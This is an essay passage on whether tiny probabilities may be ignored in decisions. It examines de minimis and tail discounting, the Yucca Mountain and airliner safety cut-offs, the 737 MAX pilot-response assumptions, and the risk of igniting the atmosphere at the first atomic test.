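The engineer needs a rule for choosing the description, and the cut-off doesn't provide one. Always using the broadest description wouldn't give her a usable answer. "The dam fails" is broader than "section 37 fails", but "something kills people in the town this year" is broader still, and its probability is almost certainly above the cut-off. Expected utility avoids the problem because a hundred chances of 1 in 100,000 have the same weight in the calculation as one chance of 1 in 1,000, so the result doesn't depend on how finely she divides the dam.

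### Repeated risks and large populations

Small risks also add up when people take them often. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of about 8 in a million. This is far below Buffon's cut-off, but someone who did it every day for fifty years would have a 14% chance of being hit. One reply is to judge the habit instead of the single crossing, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* does when it treats wearing a seatbelt as a policy for a lifetime of driving. This gives most drivers sensible advice, but a woman making her last drive before she gives up her licence should wear a seatbelt too, and she has only one journey to consider.

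The problem is harder when the risks fall on different people, because nobody may ever notice the total. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) build a dilemma on this in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. The de minimis principle is the regulators' name for the rule that one may ignore sufficiently small risks. Suppose that 500,000 households use a new preservative, which has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in each household. Every household ignores the risk, but the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

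A death that is practically certain cannot be negligible, so the cut-off has to apply to the whole population. But then a regulator must also consider future users and other chemicals that may be used later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody could do this, and that the principle therefore doesn't save effort, which was supposed to be its justification.

They also argue that no fixed limit could suit every population. The philosopher Martin Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. In a world of 10²⁰ people, that risk would kill 100 million. Peterson thought the limit was vague, as Keefe thinks the threshold for belief is. Vagueness would explain why people disagree about a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, but the limit would still have to depend on the number of people at risk.

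Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, replied on behalf of risk analysts that the principle is useful in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded to this defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* They had already argued that their objections arise at every level of knowledge for which someone sets a threshold, so demanding better evidence would not be enough. This seems right about the principle as a theory of rational choice. A safety office could still use a cut-off to sort incoming reports, provided that someone else regularly adds up the risks it has dismissed.

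### Ignoring outcomes, states or tails

The simplest version of discounting ignores every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off. Lundgren and Stefánsson object to this rule using an example of two playground paints, identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the cut-off, the rule ranks the paints as equally good. This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some possible case.

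Defenders of the rule can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, and would then choose the safer paint. But if the safer paint costs one cent more, there is no tie, and the rule selects the other paint. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* adds that in more complicated cases the rule violates dominance even with tie-breaking.

Another difficulty is that every possible outcome may be below the cut-off. Suppose that if the dam fails, the water in the town could reach any of a hundred equally likely depths. Each depth has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the engineer would ignore them all. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the example of somebody who will live for a randomly chosen fraction of a year. Every exact length of life has a probability of zero, and ignoring them all would leave nothing to evaluate.

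A planner could instead ignore improbable states of the world, such as "section 37 is cracked", whatever their outcomes. If she ignores the same states for every option, she compares the options under the same conditions. The depth of the water no longer matters, because all hundred depths can follow from the single state "the dam fails". But states can be divided as easily as outcomes, and Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists dependence on description among the problems with this approach. Within the states she ignores, the planner is also indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one.

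If she decides separately for each comparison which states to ignore, her preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a hundred steel anchors hold the dam in place. Replacing one with a cheaper model saves €100 and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure that would cost €50 million. The engineer ignores that chance and makes the swap. She does the same for each of the other anchors, which in total saves €10,000 and adds a risk of about 1 in 1,000, with an expected cost of about €50,000. When she compares the finished dam with the original, the difference in risk is above her cut-off, so she prefers the original. A supplier could charge her several thousand euros to restore the original anchors and then start again with the first swap.

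Tail discounting ranks outcomes from worst to best, which solves the problem of dividing outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas put an outcome in the bad tail if the probability of that outcome or anything worse is below the cut-off, and in the good tail if the probability of that outcome or anything better is below it. The planner compares options by their expected value without the tails, and considers the tails only to break ties. In the dam example, the nine greatest depths have a combined probability of 9 in 100,000, so they are in the bad tail. The other 91 depths still count, so the engineer plans for a flood.

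This removes the part of the distribution that matters most to somebody concerned with catastrophes. A disaster with a total probability of 1 in 20,000 counts only to break ties, whether it would kill ten people or everyone. Whether a planner should prevent a disaster can also depend on unrelated dangers. Suppose a chemical leak has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing 100 people. If nothing worse can happen, the leak is in the tail and the planner ignores it. But if there is also a volcano that nobody can control, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of erupting and killing 1,000 people, eruptions fill the entire worst 1 in 10,000 of the distribution. The leak is then outside the tail and she should pay to prevent it, although it is no more probable or deadly than before.

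Discounters need a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, since some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

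Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, devotes four papers to the idea of ignoring tiny probabilities. One of the arguments she disputes is that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, fails because the risks of human extinction are low enough to ignore. According to *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, she replies that it is unclear what the simplest form of discounting implies about those risks, and that tail discounting does not undermine longtermism. A planner who wants to use a cut-off to set aside extinction risks therefore has to specify which form of discounting she means, and may find that it does not justify ignoring them.

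### The devil's trades

Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to say where a series of attractive gambles should stop. In the example that opens Beckstead and Thomas's paper, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by 0.1%. She dies that night after 50,000 trades, which left her with a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

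Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for comparing gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in probability.
- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

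The proof follows the story. If the theory is not timid, some trade is attractive at every step. If it is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, so it is reckless.

Discounting at a fixed cut-off is timid. Under Buffon's rule, the woman would accept the first 9,205 trades and refuse the next, because it would take her chance of the longer life below 1 in 10,000. By then she has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for about one chance in 10,000 of a far longer life, so the cut-off hardly protects her.

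The same problem arises with bad outcomes. A planner with this cut-off would spend money to prevent a 1 in 9,999 chance of one death but nothing to prevent a 1 in 10,001 chance of a billion deaths. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about bad outcomes. Extra years of suffering do not seem to become less bad, though one could perhaps believe that extra years of happy life eventually add almost nothing.

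They also argue that timid theories make distant events matter in strange ways. Suppose n people exist in a remote galaxy with probability p, whatever we do. We can create n people here with a tiny probability q, but only if the distant people do not exist. Or we can create a trillion times as many people here if the distant people do exist, which has the much larger probability p. The second option seems far better. But if we count everyone in the universe, the probability that at least n people exist is p + q under the first option and only p under the second. On a timid theory, the second option is no better in some such cases, because no increase in numbers can make up for the slight loss of probability.

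The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson used related arguments in 2022 to defend fanaticism. He argued that people who reject it may have to find out how well life went in an ancient civilisation before they decide whether to take a gamble today. They may even know that they would take the gamble whatever historians discovered, yet have to refuse it until they find out. He concluded that fanaticism, though unpleasant, is easier to accept than these consequences.

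Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness uncomfortable too. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite good, however small, above any finite good that is certain. They also argue that a person who is unsure which theory is right, and who handles this doubt by maximising expected utility, must be reckless if she gives recklessness any credence.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside. This suits the dying woman, who can stop trading when she has had enough. But a public body usually has to explain its decisions. If it drops the calculation for one hazard but not for another, people can ask how it knew the tool had broken, and the answer may be another cut-off, this time for stakes instead of probabilities.

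### Thresholds that do not start from a number

Christian Tarsney has suggested deriving a threshold from people's uncertainty about how good the world is, which is less arbitrary than picking a number. As *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* explains, he would require a person to prefer one gamble to another only if the first stochastically dominates the second, which means that it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher one for some level. If people are already very uncertain about how good the world is, this rule can permit them to ignore a small enough probability of an extreme payoff. But the rule doesn't require them to ignore it, so a planner can't use it to decide whether she should ignore a hazard.

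In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), Martin Smith (not the Nicholas Smith who defended discounting in 2014) replaces the probability threshold with a threshold of abnormality. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A particular lottery ticket can win without one, so its winning is not abnormal, however improbable it is. This approach works better for the divided dam, because if a failure at each section would be equally abnormal, a failure somewhere is just as abnormal, no matter how the dam is divided.

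Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) gave three arguments against this theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith has since replied in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. For a planner, the most worrying cases are probably disasters that have never happened before. A dam failure of a kind no engineer has ever seen would need a great deal of explanation, but it might still have a 1 in 500 chance of happening. If the planner decides what to ignore by abnormality alone, she could leave out a hazard that Buffon's threshold would have made her consider.

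Most of these objections do not undermine Jacob Bernoulli's reason for wanting a fixed number, because the number does not have to be correct. A judge with a fixed standard cannot raise it for a friend or lower it for an enemy, and an official with a fixed cut-off cannot relax it when a precaution proves expensive. This works only if somebody also fixes what the number applies to. An official told to ignore risks below 1 in 10,000 could otherwise get around the rule by choosing whether to count the risk per day or per century, for one household or the whole country, and for one section of a dam or all hundred.

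## Nuclear waste, airliners and cut-offs written into safety rules

Officials who write a probability cut-off into a public rule can also specify its unit of time and the kind of hazard it covers. Two sets of rules do this differently. One determines which disasters the United States Department of Energy (DOE) leaves out of its safety assessment for a nuclear waste repository. The other sets how improbable a fatal failure must be for an aircraft design to be acceptable.

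### The Yucca Mountain cut-off

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in Nevada where the US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel. The repository was never built, but its safety rules are still in force. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether the Department of Energy (DOE) has met them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, DOE must show that the most exposed neighbour would probably receive no more than 0.15 millisieverts of radiation a year from the waste for the first 10,000 years. From then until a million years after disposal, the limit is 1 millisievert a year.

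DOE must list the events that could affect the site, estimate each one's probability, calculate the resulting radiation doses, and weight the doses by those probabilities. This is an expected-value calculation, except that DOE "shall not include" any event whose estimated chance is below 1 in 100 million a year. DOE may also leave out a more probable event if it would not significantly change the doses in the first 10,000 years.

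The rules state this number without deriving it. An older EPA proposal, summarised in the Code of Federal Regulations' *NRC and EPA Requirements for Postclosure Repository Performance*, had already set a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years. It called releases just above the cut-off "very unlikely" and still set requirements for them. The Yucca Mountain rules instead use "very unlikely" for events below the cut-off, which DOE must ignore.

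An earlier version of the NRC's rule, *Limits on performance assessments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000 within 10,000 years. The 2010 edition sets it at 1 in 100 million a year, which is equivalent over 10,000 years. But in 2009 the NRC had adopted dose limits for the period after 10,000 years, in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years*. DOE can therefore ignore a disaster that has almost a 1% chance of happening during the million years the standard covers. If the limit had remained 1 in 10,000 for the full million years, the annual cut-off would have been 1 in 10 billion.

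### The chance of magma reaching the waste

A volcanic eruption was the hazard with a probability closest to the cut-off. Several small volcanoes have erupted near Yucca Mountain, the latest about 80,000 years ago and roughly 20 km from the site. Magma rising through the tunnels could break open the waste containers and carry radioactive material to the surface.

DOE asked ten earth scientists to estimate how likely this was, and published the results in 1996 as the *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis*. Each expert judged how often new volcanoes form in the region and where the next ones might appear. They also had to consider the underground sheets of magma that feed volcanoes, called dikes, because a dike can cut through the repository even if the eruption happens somewhere else. In simplified form, the calculation is

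annual chance of a hit = volcanic events per year × chance that one event crosses the repository

Suppose a geologist counts three volcanic events per million years and thinks that 1 in 200 would cross the repository. The annual chance is then 1.5 in 100 million. If she decides that two neighbouring cones came from a single eruption, she may count only two events per million years, and the annual chance falls to 1 in 100 million, which is exactly the cut-off. Whether DOE has to consider a volcano at all could therefore depend on how she interprets old lava deposits.

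The study weighted the ten experts equally. Their combined mean was about 1.5 in 100 million a year, so the volcano stayed in the assessment. The 90% range ran from about 0.05 to 4.9 in 100 million, but its geometric midpoint is about 0.5 in 100 million, below the cut-off. The mean is higher because the largest estimates pull it up.

The mean is the right figure to use here, because expected harm depends only on the mean probability, however wide the range around it. Kyburg's test for a range would also keep the volcano under consideration, because the top of the range is well above the cut-off.

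The volcano stayed in the assessment, but its dose was weighted by the small chance of an eruption. For example, if an eruption would expose a neighbour to 100 millisieverts every year from then on, and the chance that one has happened by year 10,000 is 1.5 in 10,000, the volcano adds 15 microsieverts to that year's expected dose, a tenth of the limit. If the experts' mean had been 0.9 in 100 million, the volcano should have added 9 microsieverts, but under the rule it would have added nothing. When an estimate is this close to the cut-off, a small revision can remove the whole hazard from the assessment. It would be safer to exclude only hazards that are clearly below the cut-off and weight the doubtful ones by their probability.

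The earlier rule has a second class of "unlikely" events, with a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 over 10,000 years. DOE must leave these out when it checks the limits for groundwater and for accidental drilling into the waste. An eruption, at 1.5 in 10,000, is in this class, so DOE assumes in those two calculations that there will be no eruption, while giving an eruption some weight in a third. The two assumptions of no eruption are planning assumptions in Bratman's sense.

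### How the rules keep a hazard whole

The estimate was so close to the cut-off that DOE could have excluded the volcano from its analysis by splitting it into two cases. That would have repeated the mistake of the engineer with the hundred dam sections. If magma is equally likely to strike the northern and southern halves of the repository, and never strikes both, the chance of a strike on each half is 0.75 in 100 million a year, which is below the cut-off.

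The NRC's rules prevent this by applying the cut-off to classes of events. Section 63.102 defines an event class as all the specific initiating events that a common natural process can cause. For example, it says the class for seismic activity has to cover the whole range of credible earthquakes at the site. By the same definition, DOE has to judge magma in the north and south, and small and large dikes, as one class.

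Defining a class of hazards by its cause is better than leaving the description to whoever writes the report. Somebody still has to judge whether two dangers come from one process, but the regulator can check that judgement before anyone knows which hazards it will exclude. The definition does not limit the number of classes, so the risks from many separate processes, each just below the cut-off, could still add up.

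The EPA's standards also require DOE to make some assumptions regardless of how probable they are. DOE has to assume that people looking for water will drill through a waste container exactly once. It must also assume that human society, biology and technology will stay as they are at the time of its licence application. It therefore calculates the dose to a future neighbour who eats what people in the town of Amargosa Valley eat today and drinks two litres of local well water a day. Nobody expects this to be true in 900,000 years, but there is no credible way to forecast the alternatives, and the assumption gives DOE and its critics the same person to calculate a dose for.

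### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft rules limit how probable a failure condition may be, and the limit is lower for each more severe level of harm. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as losing control of the tail. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how makers of large aeroplanes can comply.

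| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The rule requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the combined operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. The FAA interprets this as a chance of around one in a billion per flight hour, and accepts calculated values up to about three times as high. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same terms and numbers. Its certification specifications, which it has amended at least as recently as *Executive Director Decision 2023/021/R* (2023),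 are formally non-binding.

The limits become stricter as the harm increases, just as a break-even probability would, but they stop tightening once a failure is classed as catastrophic. Any failure that kills at least two people is in that class, so an aircraft with 20 seats and one with 500 have the same limit.

The FAA traces the one-in-a-billion figure to British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They started from an accident rate and divided it twice:

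1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of these were due to aircraft systems, so system failures should cause fewer than one accident per 10 million hours.
3. If an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, each can have a hundredth of that allowance, or one in a billion.

The third step came later than the others. The Concorde standard limited only the total probability of all catastrophic failures, and the officials found it onerous to analyse every hazard to check that total. According to the European account of the derivation, as the training company Sofema (2024) presents it, nobody could tell whether the total met the target until they had analysed all the aircraft's systems together. The number of catastrophic failure conditions was therefore "assumed, arbitrarily", to be 100. Once each condition had its own share of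 the total, the brakes team could finish its analysis without waiting for the rudder team.

### Why dividing the total works

This method would have helped the Antarctic station leader, who dropped her fifty hazards one at a time. Suppose she had first decided to tolerate a 1% chance of any deadly accident in a winter. Divided equally, this allows 0.02% for each hazard. Each hazard had a 1% chance, so she could not have dropped any of them.

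She would not need to know how the hazards are connected, because the chance that at least one happens can never be greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(Hₙ)

If every hazard stays within its share, the total stays within the limit, whether or not the hazards tend to occur together. The guarantee fails if there are more hazards than shares. An airliner with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion, could have three times the intended accident rate.

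Equal shares can also waste money. If making one failure ten times rarer cost €1,000 and halving another cost €10 million, it would be sensible to reduce the first further and let the second exceed its share. Fixed shares rule out this trade, which a limit on the total alone would allow, but they let teams work separately and regulators check each result as it arrives.

Even a risk of one in a billion per flight hour adds up over a large fleet. Suppose 4,000 aircraft of one type each fly 2,500 hours a year for 25 years, or 250 million hours in total. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would then have a 22% chance of happening at least once, which is too high to assume it won't happen. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause 25 accidents. Many conditions are probably far rarer than the rule requires, and the FAA stresses that its figures are not targets for the accident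 rate.

### Rules that the number cannot override

The FAA requires engineers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. A supplier who calculates that a bolt will break only once in 100 billion hours still has to show what would happen if it broke. The FAA's previous guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), included the same principle.

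The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would conclude could not occur. It does not allow anyone to use probability to make this case, so it can treat a hazard as false without using a threshold.

Two parts count as one for this purpose if engineers can't show that they fail independently. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if the pumps share a fuel line that clogs once in 10 million hours, both will fail about a thousand times as often as calculated.

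Another provision stops makers from averaging a risk over hours when the fault would be harmless. Suppose that a fault can cause a crash only on landing, with a chance of 5 in a billion per flight, and that the average flight lasts ten hours. Averaged over the whole flight, the risk is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would pass. The FAA instead divides the risk per flight by one hour, which gives 5 in a billion, so it fails. Like the NRC's event classes, this provision doesn't let the party who would benefit choose how to describe the risk.

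### Comparing the two justifications

The airliner limit is less strict than the Yucca Mountain cut-off, because it is one in a billion per hour rather than 1 in 100 million per year. An aircraft that flew continuously for a year at the airliner limit would have about a 9 in a million chance of suffering a particular catastrophic failure, almost 900 times the Yucca Mountain cut-off.

The two numbers are also used differently. DOE stops considering an event that falls below its cut-off, whereas an aircraft maker has to analyse a failure in detail to show that it falls below the limit. An error in the Yucca Mountain number could therefore leave a hazard unexamined, while an error in the aircraft number would mean accepting a known hazard that is too probable. Accident records may eventually reveal the aircraft error, but there will be no record of repository failures to learn from for thousands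 of years.

The aviation standard has the better justification, because critics can challenge each step in its derivation. They can ask whether systems cause 10% of accidents, or count the failure conditions on a modern airliner and find more than 100. With the Yucca Mountain figure, there is no total to compare the excluded hazards with, so critics can only propose another number.

Still, the derivation has a weak first step. Severe accidents happened roughly once per million hours in the 1960s, but that does not show that the rate was acceptable. If flying has become safer since then, repeating the calculation with the current rate would produce a stricter limit. The FAA has kept the original values on the grounds that the safety of aircraft in service "continues to be acceptable". That reason would support one in a billion even if someone had picked the number at random, provided that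 aircraft designed under the rule proved safe. Their safety also reflects the whole method, including the assumption that single parts will fail, so it is little evidence of what the number would achieve by itself.

### The 737 MAX and the pilots who were expected to react

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, soon after taking off from Jakarta, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed all 346 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'*. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor had activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

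Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its engineers assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counteract it and, if it continued, switch off the motor moving the tail. Under that assumption, a false activation in normal flight counted as a major failure condition rather than a catastrophic one. The limit on its probability was therefore 1 in 100,000 per hour instead of 1 in a billion, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, so MCAS could rely on one sensor.

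The assumption therefore relaxed the requirement by a factor of 10,000. The chance of a crash from this cause is

P(crash) = P(false activation) × P(pilots fail to recover, given false activation)

and the analysis in effect set the last term to zero. If MCAS activated falsely once in 100,000 hours, as the limit for a major failure allows, pilots would have to fail fewer than once in 10,000 times to keep crashes below one in a billion. With one failure in 100, there would be a crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. Boeing's calculation could meet the rule at every step and still be wrong about the danger, because the most doubtful quantity did not appear in it.

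The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The pilots faced several alarms at once, and the board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect their responses, according to *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*. The NTSB left the question of whether the crews had acted properly to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

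The sensor that activated MCAS also fed other systems, so the same false reading that made MCAS push the nose down set off a stall warning and made the instruments disagree. Pilots might handle an unexpected movement of the tail well in a quiet cockpit but badly amid these alarms. The failure rate in the equation should be their rate when the sensor is faulty, which a test without the other alarms does not measure.

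Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reached a similar view in its 2019 final report on the first crash. It found that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that these assumptions had made it seem appropriate for MCAS to depend on a single sensor. The system had met the certification requirements, so the fault was partly in the guidance, as the NTSB also told the FAA in its 2019 letter.

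EASA had already warned against relying on pilots in this way. Its guidance in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* lets designers assume a qualified and trained crew, but notes that even alert, well-trained crews make errors. EASA describes past cases in which regulators accepted designs known to encourage mistakes on the assumption that training would prevent them, and considers this often inappropriate.

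In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks more of manufacturers than it did in 1988. They have to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. They should also consult pilots and human factors specialists, and consider what happens if a pilot responds wrongly or not at all. But the FAA does not think it is feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, engineers may still treat the correct response as "satisfactorily accomplished".

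Without knowing that probability, engineers can still calculate how often pilots would have to fail for the design to miss its limit, and ask whether anyone could show that they fail less often. In the example above, that rate is one failure in 10,000. To be 95% confident that pilots fail less often than that, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 realistic simulator trials with no failures. Nobody would run that many, so the design should not depend on pilots failing so rarely. Comparing two sensors is a much cheaper safeguard, and Boeing changed MCAS to do this before the aircraft returned to service.

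## The first atomic test and the chance that the calculation is wrong

When American physicists tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, they had only their calculations as evidence that it would not set fire to the atmosphere. Investigators can discover after a plane crash that pilots react more slowly than engineers assumed, but if these calculations had been wrong, nobody would have been left to investigate.

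### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the surrounding air enough for nuclei to fuse. If nitrogen fusing in one layer of air released enough heat to make the next layer fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Teller's calculations suggested this might happen. Hans Bethe, who later headed the bomb project's theoretical division, examined them. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found some unjustified assumptions and thought a runaway reaction extremely unlikely.

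Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in the report LA-602, dated August 1946. That was thirteen months after the test, so the physicists at the test must have relied on earlier work, which was probably similar.

The argument compares two rates. Hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion, but its nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes. The report calls the ratio between the two rates the safety factor:

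safety factor = energy lost by radiation / energy gained from fusion

The reaction can spread only if the safety factor is below 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that every collision between two nuclei would cause a reaction. When experimenters fired neutrons at nitrogen, reactions were at most about a sixteenth as likely. Even on the physicists' assumption, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature.

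The safety factor was smallest, about two, in air at around 100 billion degrees. But no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. In a small ball of hot air, the particles produced by fusion would escape before heating it, so the ball would need a radius of about 57 metres. Heating a ball that large would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. Its electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the escaping light, which adds a further margin.

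The report ends less confidently. It could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and it called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres, it warned, might cause a worldwide disaster through its shock and radioactivity. The calculation exaggerated the known dangers, which protected it against a wrong number but not against a process that nobody working on it had thought of.

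The physicists all went ahead as if the air would not ignite, but their credences differed. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* quotes Bethe as saying that he was completely certain it would not, and worried only that a part he had helped design might fail. Bethe was more guarded in public. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition was "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called people's concern about it "very well taken". James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

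### Three chances in a million

The best-known probability in this story comes from a 1959 report by the novelist Pearl Buck, not from LA-602. She had interviewed Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Compton reportedly told her he had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

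There is good evidence that nobody calculated either figure. Kent, a British physicist, points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which anyone could derive one. When he asked Bethe about this through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and said it was "far, far too large".

However, Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct Buck's article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported, and that he regarded a risk of about three in a million as the most he could accept. If so, Compton had a real threshold without a real probability to compare with it. The world's population was about 2.3 billion in 1945, so a risk at his threshold amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

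### Adding the chance of a flaw

LA-602 supports the claim that the air will not ignite if its argument is sound. To get a probability of ignition, one also has to consider what might happen if it is not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to do this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument for safety is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

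Suppose a safety panel calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The director of the laboratory thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the panel's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. Her credence should then be

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the panel's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The panel could lower its own figure to zero without making any noticeable difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for one such disaster. On the director's assumptions, his figure would leave her credence at 1 in 100,000 too.

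If a planner wants to treat any catastrophic hypothesis with a probability below one in a million as false, the panel's calculation is not enough. She would also need to reduce the chance of a flaw to below 1 in 10,000, or find a reason to think that a flaw would be less dangerous. Anyone who uses a fixed cut-off like Buffon's likewise has to compare it with their own credence rather than the probability given in a report.

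Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, the true probability can be much higher but only slightly lower. Allowing for error can therefore raise a tiny estimate substantially, even though the error could also mean that the panel had overestimated the danger. If the panel had estimated 10%, the same correction would have changed the result very little.

The two extra terms are harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that puts the share of medical papers that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also report that 1–2% of drug doses given in hospitals contain an error, even though lives depend on them. Physicists may well be more careful, but probably not by a factor of thousands.

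We can learn little from these rates about how dangerous a flaw would be. A paper with a misplaced decimal point is flawed, but its conclusion may still be true. If the director counts every slip as a flaw, P(not-A) is high and P(X | not-A) is low. If she counts only errors that would overturn the conclusion, P(not-A) is low and P(X | not-A) is high. Either definition is acceptable, but she must use the same one for both terms. Combining the rate of all errors with the danger from the worst ones would exaggerate the risk.

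### The Castle Bravo test

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail: the underlying theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars probe because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm.

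Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess for the yield was 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The fallout covered 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

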